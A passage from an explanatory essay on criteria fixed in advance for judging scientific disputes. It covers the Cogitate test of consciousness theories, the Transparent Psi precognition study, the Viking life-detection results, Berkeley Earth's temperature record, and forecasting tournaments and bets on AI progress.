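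The theorists also had to make their terms precise. In 2018, neither "fronto-parietal network" nor "posterior hot zone" referred to an exact set of brain regions. The theorists settled the final lists of regions only in 2021 and 2022, after the consortium had shared first results from the tuning data. The consortium says these lists matched one it had compiled from earlier studies, so the delay probably did no harm. But an outsider would have struggled to score the test from what the theorists had written in 2018.

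### What passed and what failed

| Prediction | IIT | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what a person sees | Passed, though the test was not critical for IIT | Mixed: the kind of picture, but hardly its orientation |
| What happens while a picture stays up | Passed, with gaps | Failed: no burst when the picture vanished |
| Which areas synchronise | Failed: synchrony was brief | Failed on the planned measure, passed on one added later |

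To test the first prediction, the researchers trained a program to tell faces from objects using brain activity recorded when the pictures were irrelevant to the task, then tested it on activity recorded when they were relevant, and vice versa. The program was right more than 95% of the time with electrodes at the back of the brain. With prefrontal electrodes, its accuracy reached about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, and stayed above chance for only a few tenths of a second, much as workspace theory predicts.

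For workspace theory to pass, the program also had to tell from prefrontal activity which way a picture was facing. It could do this for faces from activity at the back of the brain with all three methods, but from prefrontal activity only in the MEG data, where it scored 35% against 33% for guessing and the signal may have leaked from elsewhere. Adding prefrontal data to data from the back of the brain never made the program more accurate. This fits both IIT and workspace theory, since in workspace theory prefrontal neurons pass information on without adding any.

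The second prediction concerned how long a picture stayed on screen. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture did, and the difference between responses to faces and objects also persisted. IIT met the agreed criteria, but the supporting evidence was limited. Only 8 of the 53 face-selective electrodes showed this pattern, and information about a face's orientation faded after half a second even when the face was still on screen.

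Workspace theory did worse. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts, one at the start and one at the end. The method could detect this pattern, as it did at ten electrodes in visual areas. Ferrante and colleagues regard the pattern's absence in prefrontal cortex as the most serious result for the theory, since the screen going blank is an obvious change in what a person sees. The MEG data did not clearly support either theory on this prediction.

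IIT predicted that activity in the areas selective for faces or objects would synchronize with activity in early visual areas in a fast rhythm, the gamma band, for as long as the picture lasted. The researchers found synchrony only in slower rhythms. It died away within 0.75 seconds and was mostly a by-product of both areas reacting to the same picture. Workspace theory predicted brief synchrony between the selective areas and the prefrontal cortex, but the researchers found none in the electrode recordings using the planned measure.

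The consortium then tried a measure that tracks the strength of signals instead of the timing of their waves and is less sensitive to noise. The prefrontal link now appeared when workspace theory predicted, while the link IIT predicted was again too brief. The consortium called this analysis exploratory. It tried the second measure because the planned one had found nothing, so the result is weaker evidence for workspace theory than the same result on the planned measure would have been.

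Ferrante and colleagues set out the challenges to each theory, printed the theorists' replies and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves, and no arbiter announced a winner. Two years earlier, after the consortium presented its results at a conference in New York, Quanta Magazine's *What a contest of consciousness theories really proved* (2023) had reported that neither theory was the outright winner.

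### The theorists' explanations

Dehaene began his reply with his theory's successes. The prefrontal cortex did ignite when a picture appeared, in a way that depended on the picture, even when the picture was irrelevant to the task. He suggested that the burst at the end was missing because participants had never consciously attended to the picture's disappearance, which told them nothing useful. He thought they had probably noticed each picture and then let their minds wander.

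Part of this explanation was written down beforehand. Melloni and colleagues say that workspace theory predicts a burst at the end "if this offset is consciously detected", and that the workspace can turn to other thoughts while a picture stays the same. But they also assume that participants will experience each picture for as long as it is on the screen, and the preregistered rule counted a missing final burst against the theory. The condition about conscious detection let Dehaene explain a missing burst without giving up the theory, but the experiment included no measurement that could show, trial by trial, whether participants had detected the offset.

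His other explanations have less support in the plan. He doubted that participants were aware of the pictures' orientation, but the plan describes orientation as irrelevant to the task "despite being clearly seen". He also argued that prefrontal neurons with different preferences are so intermingled that large electrodes and scanners blur their signals together. He may well be right, and he could cite earlier studies of single neurons. But the plan predicts that orientation will be decodable from the prefrontal cortex with these same instruments. The theory leaders had also agreed that this combination of methods was the most conclusive available.

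Tononi, Koch and Boly accepted that the synchrony prediction had not been confirmed, but thought a shortage of electrodes was quite possibly the reason. Only 12 electrodes lay in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Nobody could have known this in advance, because surgeons place electrodes for medical reasons. The consortium had also planned for 50 patients but recruited 34, partly because of the pandemic. Ferrante and colleagues concede that poor coverage could explain the result.

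The IIT proponents also objected that the consortium had changed the analysis after the fact. The preregistered analysis was supposed to include only electrodes that stayed active for as long as the picture was shown, but there were too few of these, so the consortium relaxed the rule. This is the best-founded objection on either side, because the proponents were judged by a different test from the one they had accepted. Ferrante and colleagues answer that a stricter selection, limited to electrodes that were active during the task, gave similar results.

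Two more of their suggestions look like the ones Kahneman said he came up with within minutes of a bad result. One is that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, but the low-frequency synchrony in the data was also brief. The other is that tiny eye movements, which became more frequent after half a second, might have shifted the picture onto different neurons. This would explain why some signals faded, and it can be tested, but the theorists suggested it only after the signals had faded.

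### The letter calling IIT pseudoscience

In September 2023, after the conference but before the paper, Hakwan Lau and other researchers posted an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. According to the New York Times (2025), they argued that the experiment had not tested the fundamental aspects of the theory, and claimed "a duty to protect the public from scientific misinformation". They explained their objections at more length in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal that the letter "had much fervor and little fact" and that the new commentary was an attempt at damage control.

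Lau has a stake in the matter because he helped develop a rival, higher-order theory of consciousness, which Ferrante and colleagues cite as sharing the prefrontal prediction that did badly. That doesn't make his criticism wrong. The consortium itself says that the mathematical core of IIT is difficult to test directly, and Dehaene complained in his reply that the experiment had not tested phi.

Calling IIT "pseudoscience" goes further than that. One would expect proponents of a pseudoscience to avoid committing themselves to predictions that could fail embarrassingly, and Tononi, Koch and Boly committed themselves to one that did. But the failed prediction, about synchrony, concerned how the brain might implement IIT, so they can give it up and keep every equation. Their conduct in the experiment is a reasonable defence of them as scientists, but it doesn't settle whether any feasible experiment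 could count against phi.

### Whether the test reached the theories

The complaint about core claims also applies to workspace theory. *GNW theoretical framework*, a later defence of the theory, points out that every picture in the experiment was clearly visible. The theory's most central predictions concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, so an experiment in which people see every picture cannot test them.

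By approving the predictions, the theorists accepted that each one followed from their theory, given the assumptions in the plan, but not that it was the most important thing the theory implied. The plan calls the location of consciousness at the back of the brain an "auxiliary prediction" of IIT, so IIT's proponents had warned everyone in advance that they could lose that point and keep the theory. Pointing to this approval is a good answer to a theorist who says after a failure that the prediction never mattered, but it doesn't answer Lau, who hadn't approved any of the predictions.

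Approval of a prediction also doesn't make its success stronger evidence. Dehaene noted that any physiologist would expect visual areas to stay active while a picture is on the screen, since visual neurons respond selectively even under general anaesthesia. Workspace theory implies the same activity, although on that theory it is unconscious. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore close to 1 between the two theories, so IIT gained very little support from passing. The consortium agreed that the successful predictions fit other theories too. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories based in the biology of the brain.

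The failed predictions are more informative. The predicted burst at the end followed from the workspace account of how consciousness is updated, and IIT's proponents derived lasting synchrony from their view that the parts of an experience are causally bound together. Both predictions were surprising enough that a success would have impressed people who didn't already hold the theory. The core-claims objection is therefore strongest against the claim that the experiment supported a theory, and much weaker as a defence of a theory whose predictions failed.

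### What changed afterwards

Neither side gave up its theory. In *L'ignition, une signature cérébrale de l'accès à la conscience*, a February 2026 lecture, Dehaene (2026) still presented ignition as a key prediction of workspace theory. A week later, in another lecture at the Collège de France (2026), he defended the idea that the prefrontal cortex encodes conscious content, citing a 2022 study in which prefrontal neurons tracked what an animal was seeing even though it did not have to report anything. That study came out before the Cogitate results, so it gave him a legitimate reason to be less shaken by them than an outsider would be.

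We can't say how much less, because nobody recorded the theorists' probabilities. Suppose a proponent is 90% sure of workspace theory, and thinks beforehand that the final burst has an 80% chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 10% chance if it is false. When the burst fails to appear, the odds should fall from 9:1 to 2:1, a probability of about 67%. But if the proponent decides afterwards that wandering attention made the burst only 30% likely even if the theory is true, the odds fall only to 7:1, or about 88%. In either case, the proponent could publicly call the result "challenging", the word Dehaene used. If the proponent had written down the 80% in advance, everyone could have seen that it was later changed to 30%.

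Koch did concede a more clear-cut bet. He had wagered with the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find the seat of consciousness in the brain by 2023, and that year he admitted he had lost, according to Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness*. The bet must have been easier to settle because it had a deadline and did not require him to say that IIT was false.

The experiment did narrow some of the disagreements. Critics of workspace theory can no longer easily claim that the prefrontal cortex responds to pictures only when people have to do a task with them. The IIT proponents allowed that parts of the prefrontal cortex might contribute some abstract aspects of seeing a face. On the other side, Ferrante and colleagues ask whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, or only categories and other abstract content. The consortium has made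 its recordings public, so other researchers can use them to examine these questions. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* describes one part of the recordings.

Outsiders have drawn harsher conclusions. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) reports on a paper in *Neuron* in which Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, two senior figures in the field, argue that the grand theories have not proved their worth. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the experiment's more important lesson lies in its measurements, because several theories share the predictions it tested. The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) blames the field's impasse on the assumption that waking life is a stream of conscious representations. The experiment made a similar assumption, that people were conscious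 of each picture for as long as it was shown.

Adding up the results was also a problem. The consortium had given the predictions different weights beforehand, but it had no formula for combining a pass on one with a failure on another across three recording methods, and it called for one to be developed. *No Support Beyond Reach* (2026) presents the second version of an index meant for such comparisons, which accounts for how central a measure is to each theory. Such a formula would be most useful if the theorists accepted it before they knew whose theory it favoured.

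Some of the excuses have become proposals for experiments. Dehaene suggested making the disappearance more interesting, for example by having an object slip behind a screen, to see whether the final burst then appears. The consortium's second experiment, part of the original plan, supplies the contrast he found lacking by distracting people so that they miss some pictures and see others that are physically just as strong. A sister project will test the two theories in monkeys and mice, using more precise recordings and interventions that change brain activity directly, to find out whether a region is necessary for seeing and not just active. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design. Its authors include Koch, Tononi and Lionel Naccache, who has worked on workspace theory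 with Dehaene since 2001.

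## Criteria fixed in advance for telepathy-type effects, life on Mars and global warming

The Cogitate Consortium had no formula for combining a pass on one prediction with a failure on another. Zoltan Kekecs, a psychologist in Budapest, and his colleagues wrote one for their test of precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. Precognition is an even more contentious subject than consciousness, and parapsychologists class it with telepathy as extrasensory perception (ESP), or "psi". Kekecs and his colleagues also drafted their paper's conclusion before collecting any data.

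### Bem's experiment, repeated by both sides

Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell, reported nine precognition experiments in 2011. In the first, participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture. The computer chose the side at random after each guess, so people should have been right about half the time. When the picture was erotic, Bem's participants were right on 53.1% of 1,560 trials. Most psychologists attributed the results to loose methods and journals' preference for positive results. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a sceptic, repeated the experiment with colleagues and found no effect, but Bem objected to their pictures.

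Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, describe how they tried to prevent another such stalemate. They invited people who had published on Bem's work to help design the next attempt, and 15 believers and 14 sceptics joined, including Bem and Wagenmakers. The paper's supplement, *The Transparent Psi Project* (2023), explains how the panel reached agreement. Members rated the plan from 0 to 9 for general quality and protection against questionable research practices. The team had defined consensus beforehand as a median of at least 8 on both, with little spread. The first draft got only 7 for quality. The second passed, and the ten believers who rated it gave it slightly higher scores (medians of 8.5 and 9) than the thirteen sceptics did (8 and 8).

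The statistician Andrew Gelman turned down the invitation. In *Why I’m not participating in the Transparent Psi Project* (2017), he wrote that "all the preregistration in the world" won't solve the problem of small effects and poor measurements. Psi Encyclopedia's *Transparent Psi Project* quotes Kekecs's reply that ESP is a useful subject for this very reason. If ESP doesn't exist, the positive findings in its literature show what bias alone can do.

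The team measured the evidence mainly with Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios between two hypotheses. Here the ratio is how many times more probable the guesses are if people are right exactly half the time than if they do better. To calculate it, the researchers had to assume how much better people would do. They used three different assumptions and added a conventional test that needs no such assumption.

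| Test | Assumed hit rate if precognition is real | Supports chance | Supports precognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor, uniform | Anything from 50% to 100%, all equally likely | Above 25 | Below 1/25 |
| Bayes factor, Bem's range | 90% likely to be under about 71%, as Bem and two colleagues had proposed | Above 25 | Below 1/25 |
| Bayes factor, replication | Close to the 53% Bem found | Above 25 | Below 1/25 |
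| Regression | None | Confidence interval all below 51% | Confidence interval all above 50% |

The team would declare a result only if all four tests agreed. They would check only when the number of erotic trials reached 37,836, 62,388, 86,958, 111,528 or 136,080, and if the tests still disagreed at the last check, the study would be inconclusive. Fixed checks matter because a running score fluctuates, and researchers who can stop whenever they like can wait until chance pushes it past a threshold. Anyone could follow the score online, but a notice on the site said that crossing a threshold between checks would not count.

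The team also simulated thousands of experiments to see how often this rule would give each verdict.

| True hit rate | Verdict: chance | Inconclusive | Verdict: precognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| 50.2% | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 50.4% | 30% | 54% | 15% |
| 50.7% | 3% | 10% | 88% |
| 51.0% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Over 99% |

As Kekecs and colleagues acknowledge, a false discovery of precognition was therefore almost impossible, but an effect a tenth the size of Bem's would probably go undetected.

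Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 people between January 2020 and April 2022. Participants guessed correctly on 49.89% of erotic trials. All four tests favoured chance at the first check, so the team stopped at 37,836 trials. The lowest of the three Bayes factors was 72, from the range Bem had proposed. *The Psi of Eros* (Wagenmakers, 2023) puts the Bayes factor at about 180 for an effect as large as the one Bem reported.

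Nobody had to interpret the results, because the team had registered its analysis code in advance and the panel had approved a conclusion for each possible outcome. Ritchie explains in *Psychic pornography experiments can teach scientists a thing or two* that the prepared text was meant to stop either side from "weaselling out".

### What the believers did next

A Bayes factor of 72 should take someone who is 90% sure that Bem's procedure works down to 11%, and someone who is 99% sure down to 58%. The panel members had not promised to change their beliefs by any particular amount. The second survey asked them to rate the likelihood of ESP from 0 to 10, so the team has a record of their prior beliefs, but it did not ask how much a failure would lower that rating. Kekecs and colleagues said they would survey the panel again some years after publication.

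So far, the best evidence about the believers is second-hand. Wagenmakers was surprised to see several of them say in an online forum that they had revised their views on "retroactive influences on cognition". He doubted that he would have done the same if the experiment had favoured Bem. He suspected he would still have thought a flaw in the protocol far more likely than precognition.

Other parapsychologists criticised the test. Patrizio Tressoldi, who sat on the panel, ran the laboratory in Padua and co-wrote the paper, argued in a commentary that researchers should select promising participants and put them in a state of mind thought to favour psi. He may be right, but Bem's participants were ordinary undergraduates too. If such people can't show precognition, Bem's 53% must have been due to luck or error. According to Psi Encyclopedia, Dean Radin objected to strict preregistration and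 detailed recording, arguing that observing a system can change it. If so, a failure to find psi would be weaker evidence against it when researchers had looked more carefully.

Chris Roe, a parapsychologist at the University of Northampton, raised more specific objections in a published debate, *Will the debate about 'psi' ever be settled?* (Roe, French and Taylor, 2024). He objected that 60% of the trials took place in groups. He also noted that the project's collaborators had a median score of only 1.5 on a scale of belief in the paranormal, and he thought their doubts might have influenced the participants. But that score was for the heads of the laboratories. The experimenters who met the participants had a median of 5 out of 36, which is still low, and the hit rate did not vary with their belief. The panel had accepted group testing as one of the changes to Bem's procedure. Roe is not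 among the panel's named members, so he had not agreed to this, but the agreement is a fair answer to anyone who accepted the change and later objected to it.

The conclusion the panel approved was also narrow. It said only that Bem's procedure, used in this way, was unlikely to produce evidence of ESP. It allowed that ESP might depend on unknown conditions, or be too rare or too weak for this design to detect, so Tressoldi can go on believing in ESP without breaking his word. In *The Transparent Psi Project*, French, another sceptic from the panel, says he thinks the experiment showed "as conclusively as humanly possible" that the original effect isn't real, though that claim covers only that effect.

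The thresholds for and against precognition were equally strict on paper, but a positive result would have been easier to attack than the null result was. James Kennedy, a panel member with experience of auditing clinical trials, reviewed the project after publication. He found that an outside service meant to track every change to the software had stored only the starting version. The server had overwritten its access log every few days, and the computing auditor, who was meant to be independent, had published with the head of one of the laboratories. In their *Correction to* the paper (2023), Kekecs and colleagues agreed that these lapses hardly affect a null result but could have cast doubt on a positive one.

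Kekecs later joined another team that ran the procedure three more times, online. In *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) report 420,472 trials and no sign of Bem's effect. In the first study, people guessed slightly worse than chance, at 49.48%. The team predicted the same for the second study, and in 127,000 new trials people scored 49.65%. The p-value was 0.013, below psychology's usual threshold of 0.05. In a third study of 217,800 trials, the rate was 50.07%. Walleczek and colleagues think a statistical fluke or a fault in the method is a more plausible explanation than psi. Their second study met a clear threshold, but one that was too easy to pass for a claim this improbable.

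### Signs of life in Martian soil

Kekecs could set a precise threshold because everyone knew that without precognition people would be right half the time. The scientists who landed two Viking spacecraft on Mars in 1976 had no such baseline, because nobody knew how lifeless Martian soil behaves when it gets wet.

In the Labeled Release experiment, led by the engineer Gilbert Levin, each lander squirted a weak nutrient solution onto a soil sample. The nutrients contained radioactive carbon, so any microbes that consumed them should have given off radioactive gas. *Clays and the Origin of Life* describes this gas as the intended proof of living microorganisms. Ordinary chemistry might also produce gas, so the lander heated a second sample to about 160 °C for three hours, enough to kill anything known on Earth, before adding the nutrients. Gas from the fresh soil and little or none from the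 heated soil would indicate life.

Both landers got this result. Someone who knew only the criterion and the readings would have concluded that there was life on Mars.

Another instrument on the landers, however, heated soil and looked for organic molecules, the carbon compounds of which all known life is made, and found none at a level of one part per billion. In another experiment, soil released a burst of oxygen as soon as it came into contact with water. The oxygen appeared too quickly to come from living things, and heating the soil beforehand did not prevent it. According to *What Is Life—and How Do We Search for It in Other Worlds?*, the Labeled Release results would plausibly indicate life if considered alone, but the lack of organic material is the main argument against that reading.

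The oxygen suggested that the soil contained oxidants, reactive chemicals that might decompose nutrients and release gas without microbes. Some oxidants, such as hydrogen peroxide, break down when heated, so they would also pass Levin's control test. When Levin's team added a second dose of nutrients, there was no new burst of gas, although microbes should have produced one. *Venus-Earth-Mars* reports the mission biologists' conclusion that ultraviolet light, extreme dryness and oxidising chemistry had made the surface sterile.

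Levin's criterion relied on the auxiliary assumption that only life would react with the nutrients and stop reacting after being heated. Most scientists gave up that assumption because of findings from separate instruments, chosen before launch. A finding of no organic molecules would have worried any biologist who had considered the possibility in advance. The change still resembles goalpost shifting, because scientists made it after seeing a result they found hard to believe. The mistake was to set a criterion for one experiment without saying what would follow if results from the others conflicted with it.

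Levin rejected the verdict. Until his death in 2021, he maintained that the data had met the criterion and that nobody had found an oxidant that matched the full pattern of results. Heating the soil to only about 50 °C had greatly weakened the reaction, and soil kept in the dark for months had stopped reacting. Microbes might well behave like this, but the pattern was harder to explain with a simple peroxide. He also argued that the instrument for detecting organic molecules was too insensitive for its results to outweigh his.

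Later evidence helped Levin on this last point. In 2008 the Phoenix lander found perchlorate, a salt of chlorine and oxygen, in Martian soil. *An organics-forward approach to searching for life on Mars* explains that perchlorate attacks organic molecules when heated. The Viking instrument heated its samples, so it had probably destroyed the molecules it was meant to detect. Researchers who reexamined the Viking data found traces of chlorobenzene, a likely product of that reaction, and two later rovers have detected organic matter directly. The main argument against Levin had therefore also depended on a faulty auxiliary assumption, that the Viking instrument would detect organic matter if it was there.

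This doesn't prove Levin right, because organic matter can arrive on meteorites or form without life. The discovery of perchlorate removed the best objection to life, but it also strengthened the rival explanation by supplying a better candidate for the missing oxidant. Laboratory work published in 2013 showed that radiation like that on Mars turns perchlorate into compounds that can release gas from nutrients like Levin's. *Life on Venus?*, a recent review, says that the scientific community has not accepted the Labeled Release result as a detection of life. Gerald Soffen, Viking's chief scientist, kept wondering whether he should have put a microscope on the lander.

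Astrobiologists have since moved away from single criteria. In 2018 Marc Neveu and colleagues proposed a "ladder of life detection", which ranks possible signs of life by how strong the evidence from each would be. In 2021 James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and colleagues proposed a scale of confidence with seven levels:

1. Researchers detect a possible sign of life.
2. They rule out contamination.
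3. They show that life could produce the signal in that environment.
4. They rule out all known non-biological sources.
5. They find a second, independent sign.
6. They rule out the alternative explanations that others have proposed since the announcement.
7. They make follow-up observations of behaviour that life there should show.

The Labeled Release result never got past the fourth level, because the scientists could not rule out oxidants. The sixth level is unusual for a criterion because it allows for explanations nobody has thought of yet, so critics can propose one without breaking the agreed procedure. But a determined critic can always think of another explanation, and the scale sets no deadline for proposing them. The scale is better than Levin's criterion for reporting how strong the evidence is, but worse for holding anyone to a verdict.

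### Anthony Watts and the temperature record

The problem with the Viking criterion was that nobody knew much about Mars. The Berkeley Earth dispute concerned weather stations on Earth, which are much better understood, and the problem there was the wording of a promise.

Berkeley Earth says its founders set it up in early 2010 to address sceptics' main concerns about global warming and the land temperature record. Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, led it. Anthony Watts, a former television meteorologist, had argued for years on his blog, Watts Up With That, that badly placed weather stations, such as those next to hot air vents, distorted the record. Carbon Brief's *Sceptics make BEST U-turn as study indicates warming* reports that Watts visited the team and helped it choose stations. On 6 March 2011, in a post that Skeptical Science quotes, he promised to accept "whatever result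 they produce", even if it disproved his premise. He called this a bold step and told readers to ignore "the little yippers" who wanted to attack the project before seeing its results. The Idiot Tracker's *Quote of the Day* (2012) adds that he praised the team's openness, whether it found warming, cooling or no trend.

At the end of March, within a month of the promise, Muller told a House committee that the early results resembled the existing records. Watts was angry, and when a journalist brought up his promise, he asked for a correction, as Salon's *How to make climate skeptics angry* (2011) recounts. His objection was fair at this stage, since Muller was relying on a preliminary analysis of about 2% of the data, but the promise had not specified which result would count.

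The full results came out on 20 October, with the data, the code and four papers that no journal had yet reviewed. Morello (2011) reported in *Koch-backed research effort finds Earth is warming* that land temperatures had risen by about 1 °C since the 1950s. According to a press report on Metabunk, the team found no significant difference in trend between well placed and badly placed stations. Skeptical Science noted that rural stations had warmed as much as urban ones, or slightly more.

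Watts rejected the findings. One of his reasons was that the team had published them before peer review, which he called "troubling". *Spinning and armwaving deniers decide how best to deny BEST* (thinc.blog, 2011) sets his promise beside his complaint of a "rush to judgement, peer review be damned". Muller answered that physicists routinely circulate drafts so that colleagues can find the mistakes. It's reasonable to want peer review, but Watts had not asked for it in March, when he praised the project for its openness. He also did not apply the standard consistently. In July 2012 he released his own draft before peer review, arguing that badly placed stations had roughly doubled the apparent warming in the United States. He still did not accept Berkeley Earth's papers after journals published them in 2012 and 2013.

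He also said that the warming itself "was never in contention" and that sceptics questioned only its size and causes. Freethought Blogs' *Anthony Watts struggles with climate change facts* (2011) replied that Watts had long used the warmth of cities to dismiss the temperature record. The critics were partly unfair. In a post that Grist quotes, written before the results came out, Watts had conceded some warming and said that the issue was "magnitude, uncertainties, and cause". The 2011 results did not deal with the cause, so he could consistently keep disputing it. But he had also said in that post that the project would get closer to the truth about the magnitude, which it did, and its figure agreed with those he had distrusted.

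Watts's most technical objection was that the team had compared stations over sixty years using quality ratings, gathered by his volunteers, that covered a much shorter period. A station that was badly placed in 2009 might have been well placed in 1955. This is a serious objection to the method, and it could have gone into an agreement in March, when he was advising the team. It would have helped him less than he may have hoped, because a paper he had recently co-written on American stations over about thirty years found that poor placement pushed daily highs and lows in opposite directions and left the average trend almost unchanged.

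Watts offered to accept any result at all, which sounded stronger than anything the psi panel had signed. But he hadn't said which premise he meant, whether "accept" covered a draft, or what he would then stop claiming, so he could reject the findings without contradicting any specific term of his promise. If he and Muller had agreed, for example, on the largest difference between good and bad stations that would count as negligible, which years it would cover, and whose review had to come first, he would have had to give up his claim about station placement or openly break the agreement.

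### Richard Muller's change of mind

Climate scientists were unimpressed by the results for a different reason. RealClimate (2011), a blog run by researchers in the field, compared them to the headline "Man Finds Sun Rises At Dawn". For people who already trusted the existing records, another that agreed with them was little evidence. Muller had not trusted those records because he worried about urban heat, poor stations, the selection of data and other groups' adjustments, and he had designed the project to check each of these. After seeing the results, he said publicly that the warming was real and that earlier estimates had been right.

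In July 2012 Muller went further, announcing in the *New York Times* that he was a converted sceptic and now thought humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming. *A new release from Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature* (2012), on Judith Curry's blog, describes how the team had by then extended the land record back to the 1750s and estimated the effects of volcanoes and carbon dioxide. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt found it odd that Muller had announced a scientific paper in an opinion column (*Let the games begin!*, 2012).

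The evidence for this second step was weaker. Muller's team had mainly shown that a curve combining carbon dioxide and volcanic eruptions fitted the temperature record well, and that changes in the Sun added little. Curry, a climatologist on the team, had been happy with the first step. In *Berkeley Surface Temperatures*, Curry (2011) called the results unsurprising but very important, and the study very well conducted. But she declined to sign the 2012 paper because she did not think the analysis justified its conclusion about the cause. Muller had not written down beforehand what would convince him of either claim, so if he had stayed a sceptic, nobody could have shown that he was breaking his word.

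## Forecasting tournaments and public bets on AI progress

Forecasters write down numbers and dates in advance, which Richard Muller did not do. In 2022 a team led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds about them. Tetlock is known for his work on superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments.

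### The tournament of 2022

The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or general existential risk. They answered 59 questions between June and October. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes four stages. Participants forecast alone, then in groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed groups. In the fourth stage, each mixed group read another group's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and most spent dozens of hours on the task.

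The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The organisers couldn't check forecasts about 2100 in 2022, so for distant questions they rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts. They also paid bonuses for persuasive written arguments. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

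| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI, and four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people seek confirmation of their existing views when the risk of embarrassing feedback is far enough in the future. As evidence, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the distant future and overestimated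 how worried everyone else was.

There may be more mundane reasons too. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, whose feedback often took more than a week to arrive. Another said they had never seen a comment thread change anyone's mind on such a complicated subject. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. An expert who had already heard the sceptics' arguments many times had no reason to change their view on hearing them again.

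Participants in the tournament stated their beliefs, but the organizers didn't ask what they would believe if their short-term forecasts failed. When those forecasts came due, no one had committed in advance to revising their views.

### The first 38 answers

Counting each date and sub-question separately, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that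 didn't happen.

The two groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
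| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view. But all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so the combined ratio is much smaller.

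The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by more than superforecasters did. Someone who assumed that every new technology would advance quickly would have done well on the AI questions but badly on the hydrogen question.

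Still, another experiment produced a similar result for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which professional forecasters also badly underestimated AI scores on MATH and similar tests. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities more closely matched how often things happened, while superforecasters continued to underestimate the scores.

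The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, for AI and for the other threats. The test combined the AI questions with those on nuclear weapons and hydrogen, so it might have missed a link between accuracy on AI in particular and views on its dangers. But the result gives no reason to put more trust in the experts' fears about extinction, and neither side can cite it as evidence that the better forecasters share its view.

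The next large batch of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put this at 1% and experts at 9%. This is an odd way to define AGI, but it specifies who will decide whether AGI exists.

### A gold medal and one bit of credit

The median superforecaster in the tournament expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google both did so in July 2025. Both scored 35 out of 42 and solved the same five of the six problems (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

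Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, disagreed about whether AI would improve smoothly, as Christiano thought, or in sudden jumps. In early 2022, Christiano set out the terms of their bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

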